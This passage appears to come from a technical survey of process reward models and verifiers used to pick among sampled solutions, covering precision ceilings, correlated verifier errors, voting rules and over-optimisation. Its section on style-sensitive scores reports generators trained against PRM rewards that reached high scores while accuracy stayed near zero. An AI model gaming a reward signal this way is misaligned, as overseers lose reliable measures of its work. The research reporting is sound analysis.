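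ThinkPRM required little training data. Researchers had a 32B model write critiques of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step, about 8,000 labels in all. They then fine-tuned reasoning-trained models on these critiques. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than conventional PRMs built from the same models and trained on all 712,000 labels. It also did better on subsets of a science benchmark and a coding benchmark, although its training data was all mathematics.

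GenPRM, from Zhao and colleagues, adds a calculation check. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and considers the output when judging the step. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 23,000 examples, after discarding about half of the candidates because the rollout labels and a judge disagreed. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Verifier | One verdict per step | Eight verdicts combined |
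|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | – |
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as a judge | 83.7 | – |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 | – |

With eight verdicts, the 7B GenPRM outscored a conventional PRM ten times its size. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. A version trained on the same data to answer "yes" or "no" immediately scored 60.0, while the full model with eight verdicts scored 79.3 using only its analysis and 80.5 when it also ran code. QwQ-32B, the reasoning-trained model that wrote GenPRM's training examples, scored higher than any version of GenPRM. The training therefore transferred much of a larger model's checking ability to a smaller one.

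Writing out these checks takes more computation than using a conventional PRM, which scores every step in a single reading. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution. For a 500-token solution, that is two to ten times the length of the solution, or 16 to 80 times with eight verdicts. Zhao and colleagues compared GenPRM with generating more solutions and taking a majority vote on AMC23, a set of problems from a US mathematics contest. Majority voting worked better with a small token budget, and GenPRM worked better only when the budget was large.

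### How large the verifier needs to be

A system with a small generator is not small overall if it needs a large verifier. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the verifier needs to be large by training PRMs of different sizes on the same rollout data. They used labels intermediate between hard and soft ones. The generator was a 7B Mistral model that solved 29.4% of MATH-500 with one attempt per problem.

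| Solutions to choose from | 1B PRM | 3B PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 37.7% |
| 16 | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| 32 | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| 64 | 36.3% | 41.9% |

With the 1B PRM, accuracy stopped rising at 16 solutions, which the group attributed to severe over-optimisation. They describe a fall of about 2 points between 16 and 64 solutions, but their figures show a fall of only 0.7 points, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The evidence is therefore stronger for a plateau than for a decline. With the 3B PRM, accuracy kept rising up to 64 solutions and was about as high on MATH-500 as with an 8B PRM.

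On GSM8K, even the 1B PRM lost almost no accuracy when the number of solutions rose from 32 to 64, perhaps because an easier benchmark produces fewer wrong solutions that could mislead it. The verifier size needed thus depends on the difficulty of the problems and the number of attempts. Increasing the size also helps less as verifiers get larger. In the ProcessBench results, GenPRM gained 18 points from 1.5B to 7B parameters but only 2 more from 7B to 32B.

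### Solutions from an unfamiliar generator

PRMs often lose accuracy when they judge solutions by a generator that did not supply their training data. With rollout labels, part of the reason is built into the label. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, make this precise. Let r be the PRM's score for a partial solution, q₁ the chance that the model used for the training rollouts would finish it correctly, and q₂ the same chance for the generator now in use. The PRM's error is then:

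r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The term r − q₁ is the PRM's error on its training task, which more data or better training could reduce. The term q₁ − q₂ is the difference between the two models and would remain even if the PRM had learned its labels perfectly.

A PRM's scores are too high when a strong model wrote the rollouts used to train it and a weak model is generating the solutions. Qiao and colleagues confirmed this with a 2B generator. A small generator paired with an off-the-shelf PRM is usually in this situation. As in the kennel example, the strong model often recovers from a mistake, so the PRM learns to give high scores to steps with mistakes from which the weak model would not recover.

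A PRM trained on a weaker model's rollouts can score a stronger model's steps too low. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a PRM trained on Mistral's rollouts to judge solutions by a stronger generator, accuracy rose more slowly with additional samples. They suggest that the PRM gave low scores to steps from which the stronger model could reach the correct answer but Mistral could not.

Human labels avoid this problem because a step's validity does not depend on which model continues it. Zheng and colleagues found that a PRM trained on PRM800K did better than rollout-trained PRMs on ProcessBench's harder problems, even though one OpenAI generator wrote all of the PRM800K solutions and none of the ProcessBench ones. A new generator can still make errors that were not in the PRM's training data. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without access to the correct answers rejected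 68% of a weak generator's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong generator's. A stronger generator's wrong solutions may be harder to tell from right ones.

Several methods from 2026 try to correct for these errors. BetaPRM predicts a range of plausible scores to represent its uncertainty. QR-PRM and OT-PRM use a separate set of solutions to correct for the change of generator. BayesianPRM, published by Qiao and colleagues in October 2026, addresses both problems. It has several scoring heads, which are small networks that each score the same step. Another network estimates which heads are most reliable for that step and gives them more weight. The system then shifts weight towards the heads with the lowest scores by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's score and β controls the strength of the shift.

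Suppose two equally reliable heads give scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Their plain average is 0.7. With β at 0.4, the lower score gets 73% of the weight and the result is 0.61. If both heads had given 0.7, the result would be 0.7. Because the method lowers a score only where the heads disagree, it can change the ranking of solutions and therefore which one best-of-N picks, whereas lowering every score by the same amount would not.

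Qiao and colleagues tested BayesianPRM with an 8B generator on four benchmarks that combine images and text. Its predicted success rates had a mean squared error 17% lower than a standard PRM's. Average best-of-16 accuracy was 56.5% with BayesianPRM and 55.0% with the standard PRM, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote and 51.8% for a single attempt. The better estimates improved answer selection only slightly. The paper's main tests also do not include the text-only mathematics problems used in most comparisons of small and large models.

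### Scores that respond to style

A PRM learns from the text of solutions, so it can learn to reward features that tend to accompany correct reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested for this by editing solutions. PRM scores changed little when the edits changed only the style, as they should, but often did not fall when the edits made the reasoning wrong.

The study then used PRM scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The generators learned to score above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed near zero. The paper attributes 43% of the increase in reward to style. Gupta and Joshi appear to describe the same result, reporting that 43% of the gain disappeared when the solutions were rephrased.

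These figures come from training, which changes the generator so that it produces more of whatever scores well. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and only chooses among its solutions, so it is less likely to exploit the PRM's errors, though the risk grows with the number of samples.

A solution's score can change even when edits leave it correct. *EST-PRM* (2026) applied such edits to 4,687 solutions and scored them with five public PRMs. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs were most sensitive to the position of steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and a DeepSeek-based PRM were most sensitive to increases in the number of steps. The PRM that was most accurate on ordinary solutions was not always the most robust. These sensitivities matter when a system compares solutions from different generators, since one may tend to write many short steps and another a few long ones.

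## How verifier errors cap the gain from more samples

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one solution is correct, but also that the verifier accepts a wrong one. With an imperfect verifier, accuracy therefore levels off below 100%.

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct solution with probability t, its true positive rate, and a wrong solution with probability f, its false positive rate. The system draws up to N solutions and submits the first one the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects all N, the system submits nothing and fails.

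Each attempt has a probability a = tp of being both correct and accepted, and a probability s = tp + f(1 − p) of being accepted at all. The system succeeds on attempt k if the verifier rejects the k − 1 solutions before it and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding these up for k from 1 to N gives:

P(success after N samples) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which more sampling cannot change. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution. It approaches 1 as N grows, so a/s is the precision ceiling. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when the system draws all N solutions first and submits a random accepted one.

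Take p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then a is 0.18 and s is 0.26, so the ceiling is 69%.

| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% |

A large model that solves the problem 75% of the time with one attempt stays ahead however many samples the small model draws. The ceiling is easier to work with as odds:

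odds that an accepted solution is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Here the generator's odds of a correct solution are 1 to 4 and t/f is 9, so the odds that an accepted solution is correct are 9 to 4, which caps accuracy at 69%. Matching the large model takes odds of 3 to 1, so t/f must be at least 12. If t stays at 0.9, f must fall to 0.075. Accepting every correct solution while f stays at 0.1 would not be enough, because t/f would be only 10. A weaker generator needs a much better verifier. With p = 0.05, t/f would have to be at least 57. The large model could also use the verifier, and if the error rates were the same for its solutions, its ceiling would be 96%.

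With a single attempt, the system in the example does worse than the generator alone, because it submits nothing when the verifier rejects a correct solution. Filtering therefore makes sense only when the system can try again. Iyengar measured the loss from filtering single attempts for a software-engineering agent on SWE-bench Verified, another set of SWE-bench issues. The agent's patches resolved 32.5% of the issues before a language-model verifier filtered them and 25.1% after.

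The ceiling can also go unnoticed in experiments with few samples. Iyengar proves that, over N samples, false acceptances reduce the success rate by at most N times the average false positive rate. If that rate is 0.001, the reduction is at most one percentage point over ten samples, but it could be much larger over 10,000.

### Why averages across problems mislead

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting average values into it gives a ceiling that is too high. Suppose t is 0.9 and f is 0.05 on every problem in a benchmark, and the generator's success rate p is 0.6 on half of the problems and 0.02 on the other half. The ceilings are 96% on the easier half and 27% on the harder half, for an average of about 62%. Putting the average p of 0.31 into the formula would give 89%.

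The success rate also approaches its limit faster on the easier half of the problems than on the harder half. After five samples, the system succeeds on 95% of the easier problems, which is close to their limit, but on 8% of the harder ones. Almost all later acceptances are therefore on the harder problems, where 73% of accepted solutions are wrong.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Unit tests for code are an example of an accept-or-reject verifier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often programs pass such tests but are wrong. It used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, as the verifier. It then judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems.

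One HumanEval problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounds each number down to an integer. The original tests contain only integers, so the function passes them, but it fails an extended test that includes decimals.

The group sampled each model at least 200 times per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 times on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests, and the relationship was roughly linear across model families. It was stronger on problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

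Stroebl and colleagues state the condition under which no sampling budget lets a weak model catch up:

P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that it passes the tests)

The left side is the strong model's accuracy with one attempt, and the right side is the weak model's precision ceiling, averaged over the problems. With GPT-4o as the strong model, many weaker models met this condition, so they could not match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited sampling.

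The group then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct submission as 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave 0 when no program passed. They subtracted nothing for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

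The paper shows why with a simplified version of the problem, fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's results on HumanEval. Each attempt has an 87% chance of being correct on 58% of the problems and a 13% chance on the other 42%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the easier problems, the first attempt usually passes, and 96% of passing programs are correct. If several attempts have failed, the problem is probably one of the harder ones, where only 37% of passing programs are correct. The best maximum number of attempts is therefore three with a penalty of 0.7, two with a penalty of 1, and one with a penalty of 2. With a penalty of 10, the model should not attempt the problems at all.

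The curves in this experiment fall because wrong answers are penalized. In the formula, the chance of submitting a correct answer never falls as N grows, so extra attempts would not lower the score on a benchmark that treats a wrong answer the same as no answer. The best number of attempts was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially with small penalties, and their wrong submissions increased more slowly as N grew.

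The ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong solutions, including a PRM with a cut-off score. These experiments used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling.

### How the error rates change with the generator

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval+ analysis with 17 models and describes the result as a replication, but the two papers measure different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it is higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

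Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of problems and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model solves 87% and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar traces the rise in f to the choice of threshold. On MATH-500, with a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under 16 of 19 reward models. The reward models tended to score the larger model's solutions higher, whether right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what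 chance would produce.

A system can therefore correct for this shift by setting the threshold separately for each generator, though unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Some wrong answers still pass after this correction, so the ceiling remains. The smaller model's lower p also still puts it at a disadvantage.

### Submitting the highest-scoring solution

Most systems with a PRM use best-of-N instead of accepting or rejecting each solution, so the limit depends on how reliable the highest scores are. As an example, two hypothetical verifiers each give a high, middle or low score to solutions to the problem with p = 0.2.

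| Score | Verifier A: correct solutions | Verifier A: wrong solutions | Verifier B: correct solutions | Verifier B: wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Middle | 40% | 8% | 80% | 5% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If the system accepts high and middle scores, both verifiers have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so both have the 69% ceiling from before. With best-of-N, the system submits a solution with a high score once there are enough samples to include one. With verifier A, 10% of all solutions are correct with a high score and 1.6% are wrong with a high score, so accuracy approaches 86%, above the large model's 75%. With verifier B, 2% are correct with a high score and 4% are wrong with a high score, so accuracy approaches 33%.

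Accuracy with verifier B also rises at first, peaking at about 55% with nine samples, when the highest-scoring solution often has only a middle score. It then falls as high-scoring wrong solutions appear, which is a simple form of over-optimisation.

Iyengar proves the general result: best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest possible scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reached the same limit using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the acceptance threshold changes. A very strict threshold corresponds to the start of the curve, where both rates are near zero. If the slope there is m, the limit is:

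mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This is the earlier ceiling with m in place of t/f. The slope is 50/2 = 25 for verifier A and 10/5 = 2 for verifier B. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that, on any single problem, more samples can lower best-of-N accuracy only if the ROC curve gets steeper somewhere as the threshold loosens. Verifier B's curve does this, because its middle scores are more reliable than its high ones. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 samples on GSM8K, so their verifier must have had this flaw on at least some problems.

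The group compared best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one scores above a threshold. Both methods have the same accuracy limit, but rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of samples if the verifier's ROC curve never becomes steeper from left to right. For example, with an oracle and p = 0.2, rejection sampling takes five samples on average and always succeeds, while best-of-5 succeeds only 67% of the time. Rejection sampling stops early when it finds a correct solution quickly, so it can draw more samples in runs that need them. However, it is harder to run in parallel, and its total compute is harder to control.

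### Predicting large budgets from small ones

When the threshold is loose, accuracy depends mainly on whether the verifier can reject obviously bad solutions, but when the threshold is very strict or many solutions are sampled, it depends on whether the verifier can tell the best-looking solutions apart. A verifier can be good at one and poor at the other, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that results with many samples generally cannot be predicted from results with few.

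The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and prompted language models as verifiers, which scored each answer from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical across verifiers up to three samples and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4B and a 32B verifier gave the same accuracy with few samples, but a gap opened as the number of samples grew. A trial with only a few samples could therefore make a small verifier look as good as a large one.

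Measuring the verifier's error rates can give better forecasts than extending an accuracy curve. Iyengar extended the 32-sample forecasts from coverage to success using a simulated accept-or-reject verifier. The success formula was off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law, which kept predicting growth after accuracy had levelled off. With real unit tests, the formula's advantage was only about half a point. The power law was more accurate for forecasting success when submitting the top-scoring patch on SWE-bench Verified, with an average error of 1.6 points against the formula's 3.3. The formula's forecast there depends on a few extreme scores, which a small trial rarely contains.

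### Combining several weak verifiers

Combining verifiers that make different mistakes can raise the ceiling. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) does this with Weaver, a method that uses up to 33 open reward models and judge models, including PRMs.

Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote to accept or reject and drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. If the verifiers' errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Three acceptances from verifiers with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would raise the odds in the running example from 1:4 to about 182:1.

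This rule requires each verifier's error rates, which Weaver estimates mostly without labeled answers, from how often each pair of verifiers agrees. It also requires the overall share of correct solutions, which Weaver estimates from a labeled set of about 1% of the questions.

The group drew 100 solutions per question and tested the method on MATH-500 and three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and two versions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

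| System | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, majority vote | 69.0% | 30.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama 8B, Weaver with verifiers up to 8B | 80.0% | 47.1% | 70.0% |
| Llama 70B, one attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Llama 70B, majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 70B, Weaver with verifiers up to 72B | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini, one attempt | 94.4% | 74.0% | 86.7% |

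With small verifiers rather than an oracle selecting its answers, the 8B generator slightly outperformed a single attempt by the 70B model. When the 70B model also used Weaver, with larger verifiers, it led by almost 18 points and scored about as high as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

The weighting was essential. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored only 69.1% with the 70B generator, lower than majority voting did. The labeled questions mattered too. When the group replaced the tuned cut-offs for accepting a solution with a fixed value of 0.5, Weaver's average fell from 87.5% to 79.0%.

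With Weaver selecting the answers, the small model's accuracy was still 27 points below its coverage of 97.4%, while the 70B model's gap was 4 points. Part of the small model's coverage probably comes from guessing, since a model that varies its answers to a multiple-choice question will often give the right one at least once in 100 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, the 8B model's coverage was 95%, higher than the 70B model's 81%.

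Iyengar's analysis of the published Weaver scores supports the reported result in mathematics but casts doubt on the reported gain in science. The 70B model's solution with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the number of samples. On GPQA, which tests science, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than when a single judge model was used to select the solution.

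### When verifiers share mistakes

Weaver's calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether a solution is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw smaller gains as they added verifiers, which they attribute to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

Requiring several independent verifiers to accept a solution would remove the precision ceiling, but verifiers that share mistakes can leave one in place. In the running example, the false acceptance rate f is 0.1. Suppose half of the false acceptances come from wrong solutions that every available verifier accepts. Even if the system requires all of them to accept a solution, f cannot fall below 0.05. With t still at 0.9, the precision ceiling cannot rise above 82%.

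Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a system that accepts a solution only if several verifiers all accept it, when some wrong solutions are harder to detect than others. Each verifier removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so those that remain are harder to catch. In one calculation, half of the solutions are correct, every correct one passes, and each verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the verifiers' errors were independent, 99.8% of the solutions that passed five verifiers would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts on wrong solutions, the figure is 95.3%. With ten verifiers and the same correlation, it is 98.2%, and the error rate is about 3,000 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

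Extra verifiers can lower precision if they also reject correct solutions. According to Han, another verifier helps only if it accepts the remaining correct solutions more often than the remaining wrong ones. After several rounds, the remaining wrong solutions may be the ones that almost always pass, while each new round still discards correct solutions.

Measurements confirm that different models share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judge models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

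9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

A majority vote among judges has a similar weakness. If most judges accept a particular wrong answer, adding judges makes the vote more likely to accept it. Iyengar proves that a majority vote over k judge calls has a lower precision ceiling on a problem than a single call exactly when voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

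Suppose 40% of answers are correct, and every judge accepts the same 90% of them. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive. Each judge independently accepts a deceptive answer 75% of the time and any other wrong answer 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while a majority vote of many judges accepts 60%, because it accepts all the deceptive answers and none of the others. Both accept 90% of the correct answers, so voting lowers the ceiling (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 56% to 50%. If each judge instead independently accepted any correct answer with probability 0.6, the vote would accept all the correct answers and raise the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

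Iyengar tested the condition with eight judge models and solutions by a 70B Llama model, choosing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using a majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average hardly changed, and measured accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

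On GPQA, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and using nine calls reduced the rate at which they accepted wrong answers by a quarter. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 solutions to choose from and by 4.8 points with 64. Iyengar's formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 solutions when it used average judge error rates for all questions, and 4.6 points when it used rates measured separately for each question in a calibration set.

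Han recommends adding verifiers that fail in different ways, such as models from another family or checks that run code. A generator and verifier from the same family are especially likely to share mistakes. Han cites Tsui (2025), who tested 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors but could catch the same errors when someone else presented them.

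## Choosing one answer by votes and scores

To submit one answer, the system first combines the PRM's step scores for each solution into a solution score. It then chooses an answer using those scores, the number of solutions that reach each answer, or both. Different rules can give different answers from the same solutions.

### From step scores to a solution score

The usual rules score a solution by the product, minimum, average or last of its step scores. Suppose a PRM scores three solutions as follows.

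| Solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ten steps at 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Y | three steps at 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Z | one early step at 0.5, nine at 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The product favours Y, the lowest score favours X, and the average and the last score both favour Z.

The product of the step scores falls with every added step, so it depends on how finely the system divides a solution. The lowest score largely avoids this because it rates a solution only by its weakest step. The average can hide one doubtful step among nine good ones. The last score works only if it reflects earlier mistakes, as it should in a PRM trained on rollouts.

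Researchers choose a rule for combining step scores to suit the PRM, but they don't always choose the same rule for the same PRM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the lowest score for PRMs that output other real numbers. It puts the PRM from *SCAN* (2025) in the first group and multiplies its scores, while the SCAN paper uses the lowest score. Published best-of-N results for the same PRM may therefore not be comparable.

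### Three choices from eight samples

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to a problem whose correct answer is A.

| Answer | Solution scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A majority vote submits B because it counts B's four solutions regardless of their low scores. Best-of-N submits C because of a single high score. A weighted vote submits A, the only answer with both several solutions and high scores. The weighted vote would also fail if the generator had written two more solutions ending in B with scores of 0.4, which would raise B's total to 2.5.

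The three rules differ in how much they rely on the verifier, and a single power α can control this if the system raises each score to α before adding up the totals. With α = 0 every solution counts equally, which is a majority vote, and α = 1 gives the ordinary weighted vote. As α grows, the highest score outweighs all the others and the result approaches best-of-N. In the example, the winner is B at α = 0.5, A at α = 1 and C at α = 6.

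*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules using 32 solutions per problem and a 34B PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

| Generator and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 28.6% | 36.1% | 40.3% | 39.7% |
| Llemma-7B, MATH-500 | 30.0% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 29.6% | 35.4% | 39.7% | 39.5% |
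| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 85.7% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Llemma-7B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 79.0% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 88.6% |

Both rules that use the PRM beat the majority vote in every row. They differ from each other by at most 1.8 points, too little to show that either is better at this number of samples.

### Where more votes lead

Wu and colleagues also proved what happens to both kinds of vote as the number of samples n grows. Let q(y) be the probability that one solution by the generator ends in answer y, whatever its reasoning, and let r(y) be the average score of solutions that end in y. The votes then converge to these answers:

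majority vote → the answer with the largest q(y)

weighted vote → the answer with the largest q(y) × r(y)

As the number of samples n grows, expected accuracy on a benchmark approaches its limit exponentially, with a gap of order c^(−n) for some constant c > 1. More samples therefore make the vote settle on an answer, but they don't change which answer that is.

How quickly it settles depends on the gap δ between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. For a majority vote, the proof gives this bound:

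P(the vote misses the most probable answer) ≤ (number of possible answers) × exp(−nδ²/2)

The bound halves with every 139 additional samples when the gap is 10 percentage points, but with about every 3,500 when the gap is 2 points. Wu and colleagues saw accuracy level off sooner on GSM8K than on MATH, and suggest that generators spread their probability over more answers on harder problems.

For a small model, voting over many attempts can be less accurate than a single attempt. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A majority vote over many attempts will almost always fail. With many attempts, a weighted vote succeeds only if correct solutions score, on average, more than 1.5 times as high as solutions with that wrong answer.

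The requirement is much harder to meet when correct answers are rare. If the correct answer has a probability of 1% and the leading wrong answer 40%, the correct solutions need an average score more than 40 times as high. With scores between 0 and 1, the solutions giving that wrong answer would have to average less than 0.025. Yet 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct one, so this problem would count towards coverage.

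A weighted vote does not always have a higher limit than a majority vote when the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average, although Wu and colleagues informally say it does. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40% and an average score of 0.6, one wrong answer has 35% and 0.7, and the remaining wrong answers together have 25% and 0.1. Wrong solutions average only 0.45, but the weighted vote picks the wrong answer because 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 is greater than 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A majority vote would pick the correct one. The result depends on how the PRM scores the most popular wrong answer, not on its average score for all wrong answers.

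### The plateau at large numbers of samples

The theorems help explain the plateau that Brown and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point with a majority vote, a weighted vote or best-of-N, while coverage became almost complete. On most of the newly covered problems, the correct answer appears too rarely to win a vote. Best-of-N is limited instead by the precision ceiling, which depends on how many of the highest-scoring solutions are correct.

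The scores in that experiment came from ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose reward model that ranked highly on a reasoning benchmark at the time. It was not a PRM, so the result does not show whether a verifier trained on individual steps would keep improving.

Later PRMs sometimes plateau as well, depending on the generator. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tested several reward models with best-of-N at up to 128 samples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy stopped rising after a few samples under every method, but it kept rising with the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B. The paper points out that the stronger generator already has high coverage with few samples, so further samples make few additional problems solvable. This explains the early plateau, but any remaining gap between accuracy and coverage is a failure of selection.

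In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), the best PRM reached 74.4% with best-of-N, compared with 64.4% for one attempt. Both figures are averages over six generators, and the best-of-N figure also averages the results for 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples. The difference shows that current PRMs improve small generators' results considerably, but the average doesn't show whether the gain was still growing at 128 samples. The 2024 plateau began at about 100 samples, so tests that stop at 128 cannot show that newer PRMs have overcome it.

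### When more selection lowers quality

Accuracy can also fall as the number of samples grows, as Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 samples in 2021. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated a 6B reward model's scores as the true quality of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the 6B model's preference labels and used them to pick the best of n responses.

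True quality first rose and then fell, closely following this formula for the gain R over a single response:

R = d × (a − b × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The quantity d² measures how far selection has moved the distribution of submitted responses from the generator's own. The values of a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results at up to 60,000.

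The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d² grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain falls slowly after the peak. If the peak came at 100 samples, the formula would still give 92% of the peak gain at 1,000 samples, and the gain would not reach zero until about five million. Mild over-optimisation therefore looks much like a plateau over the sample counts that most studies cover.

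Larger reward models and more training data raised peak quality. With the same reward model, a 1.2B generator gained more from selection than a 6B one. Quality peaked at almost the same d for both, so the smaller generator did not over-optimise sooner. These results may not carry over exactly to mathematics problems with right and wrong answers, because the experiment used general instructions and measured quality as a score.

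### A verifier that is partly right

A simple model shows how an imperfect verifier reduces the gain from sampling. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, assume that true quality G and verifier score P both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ. Quality then has a part that the score predicts and a part that it does not:

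G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is random and independent of the score, so best-of-N selects a solution with a high P but a Z that is zero on average. The expected gain from a verifier with correlation ρ is therefore ρ times the expected highest score among N samples, while a perfect verifier would gain the full amount.

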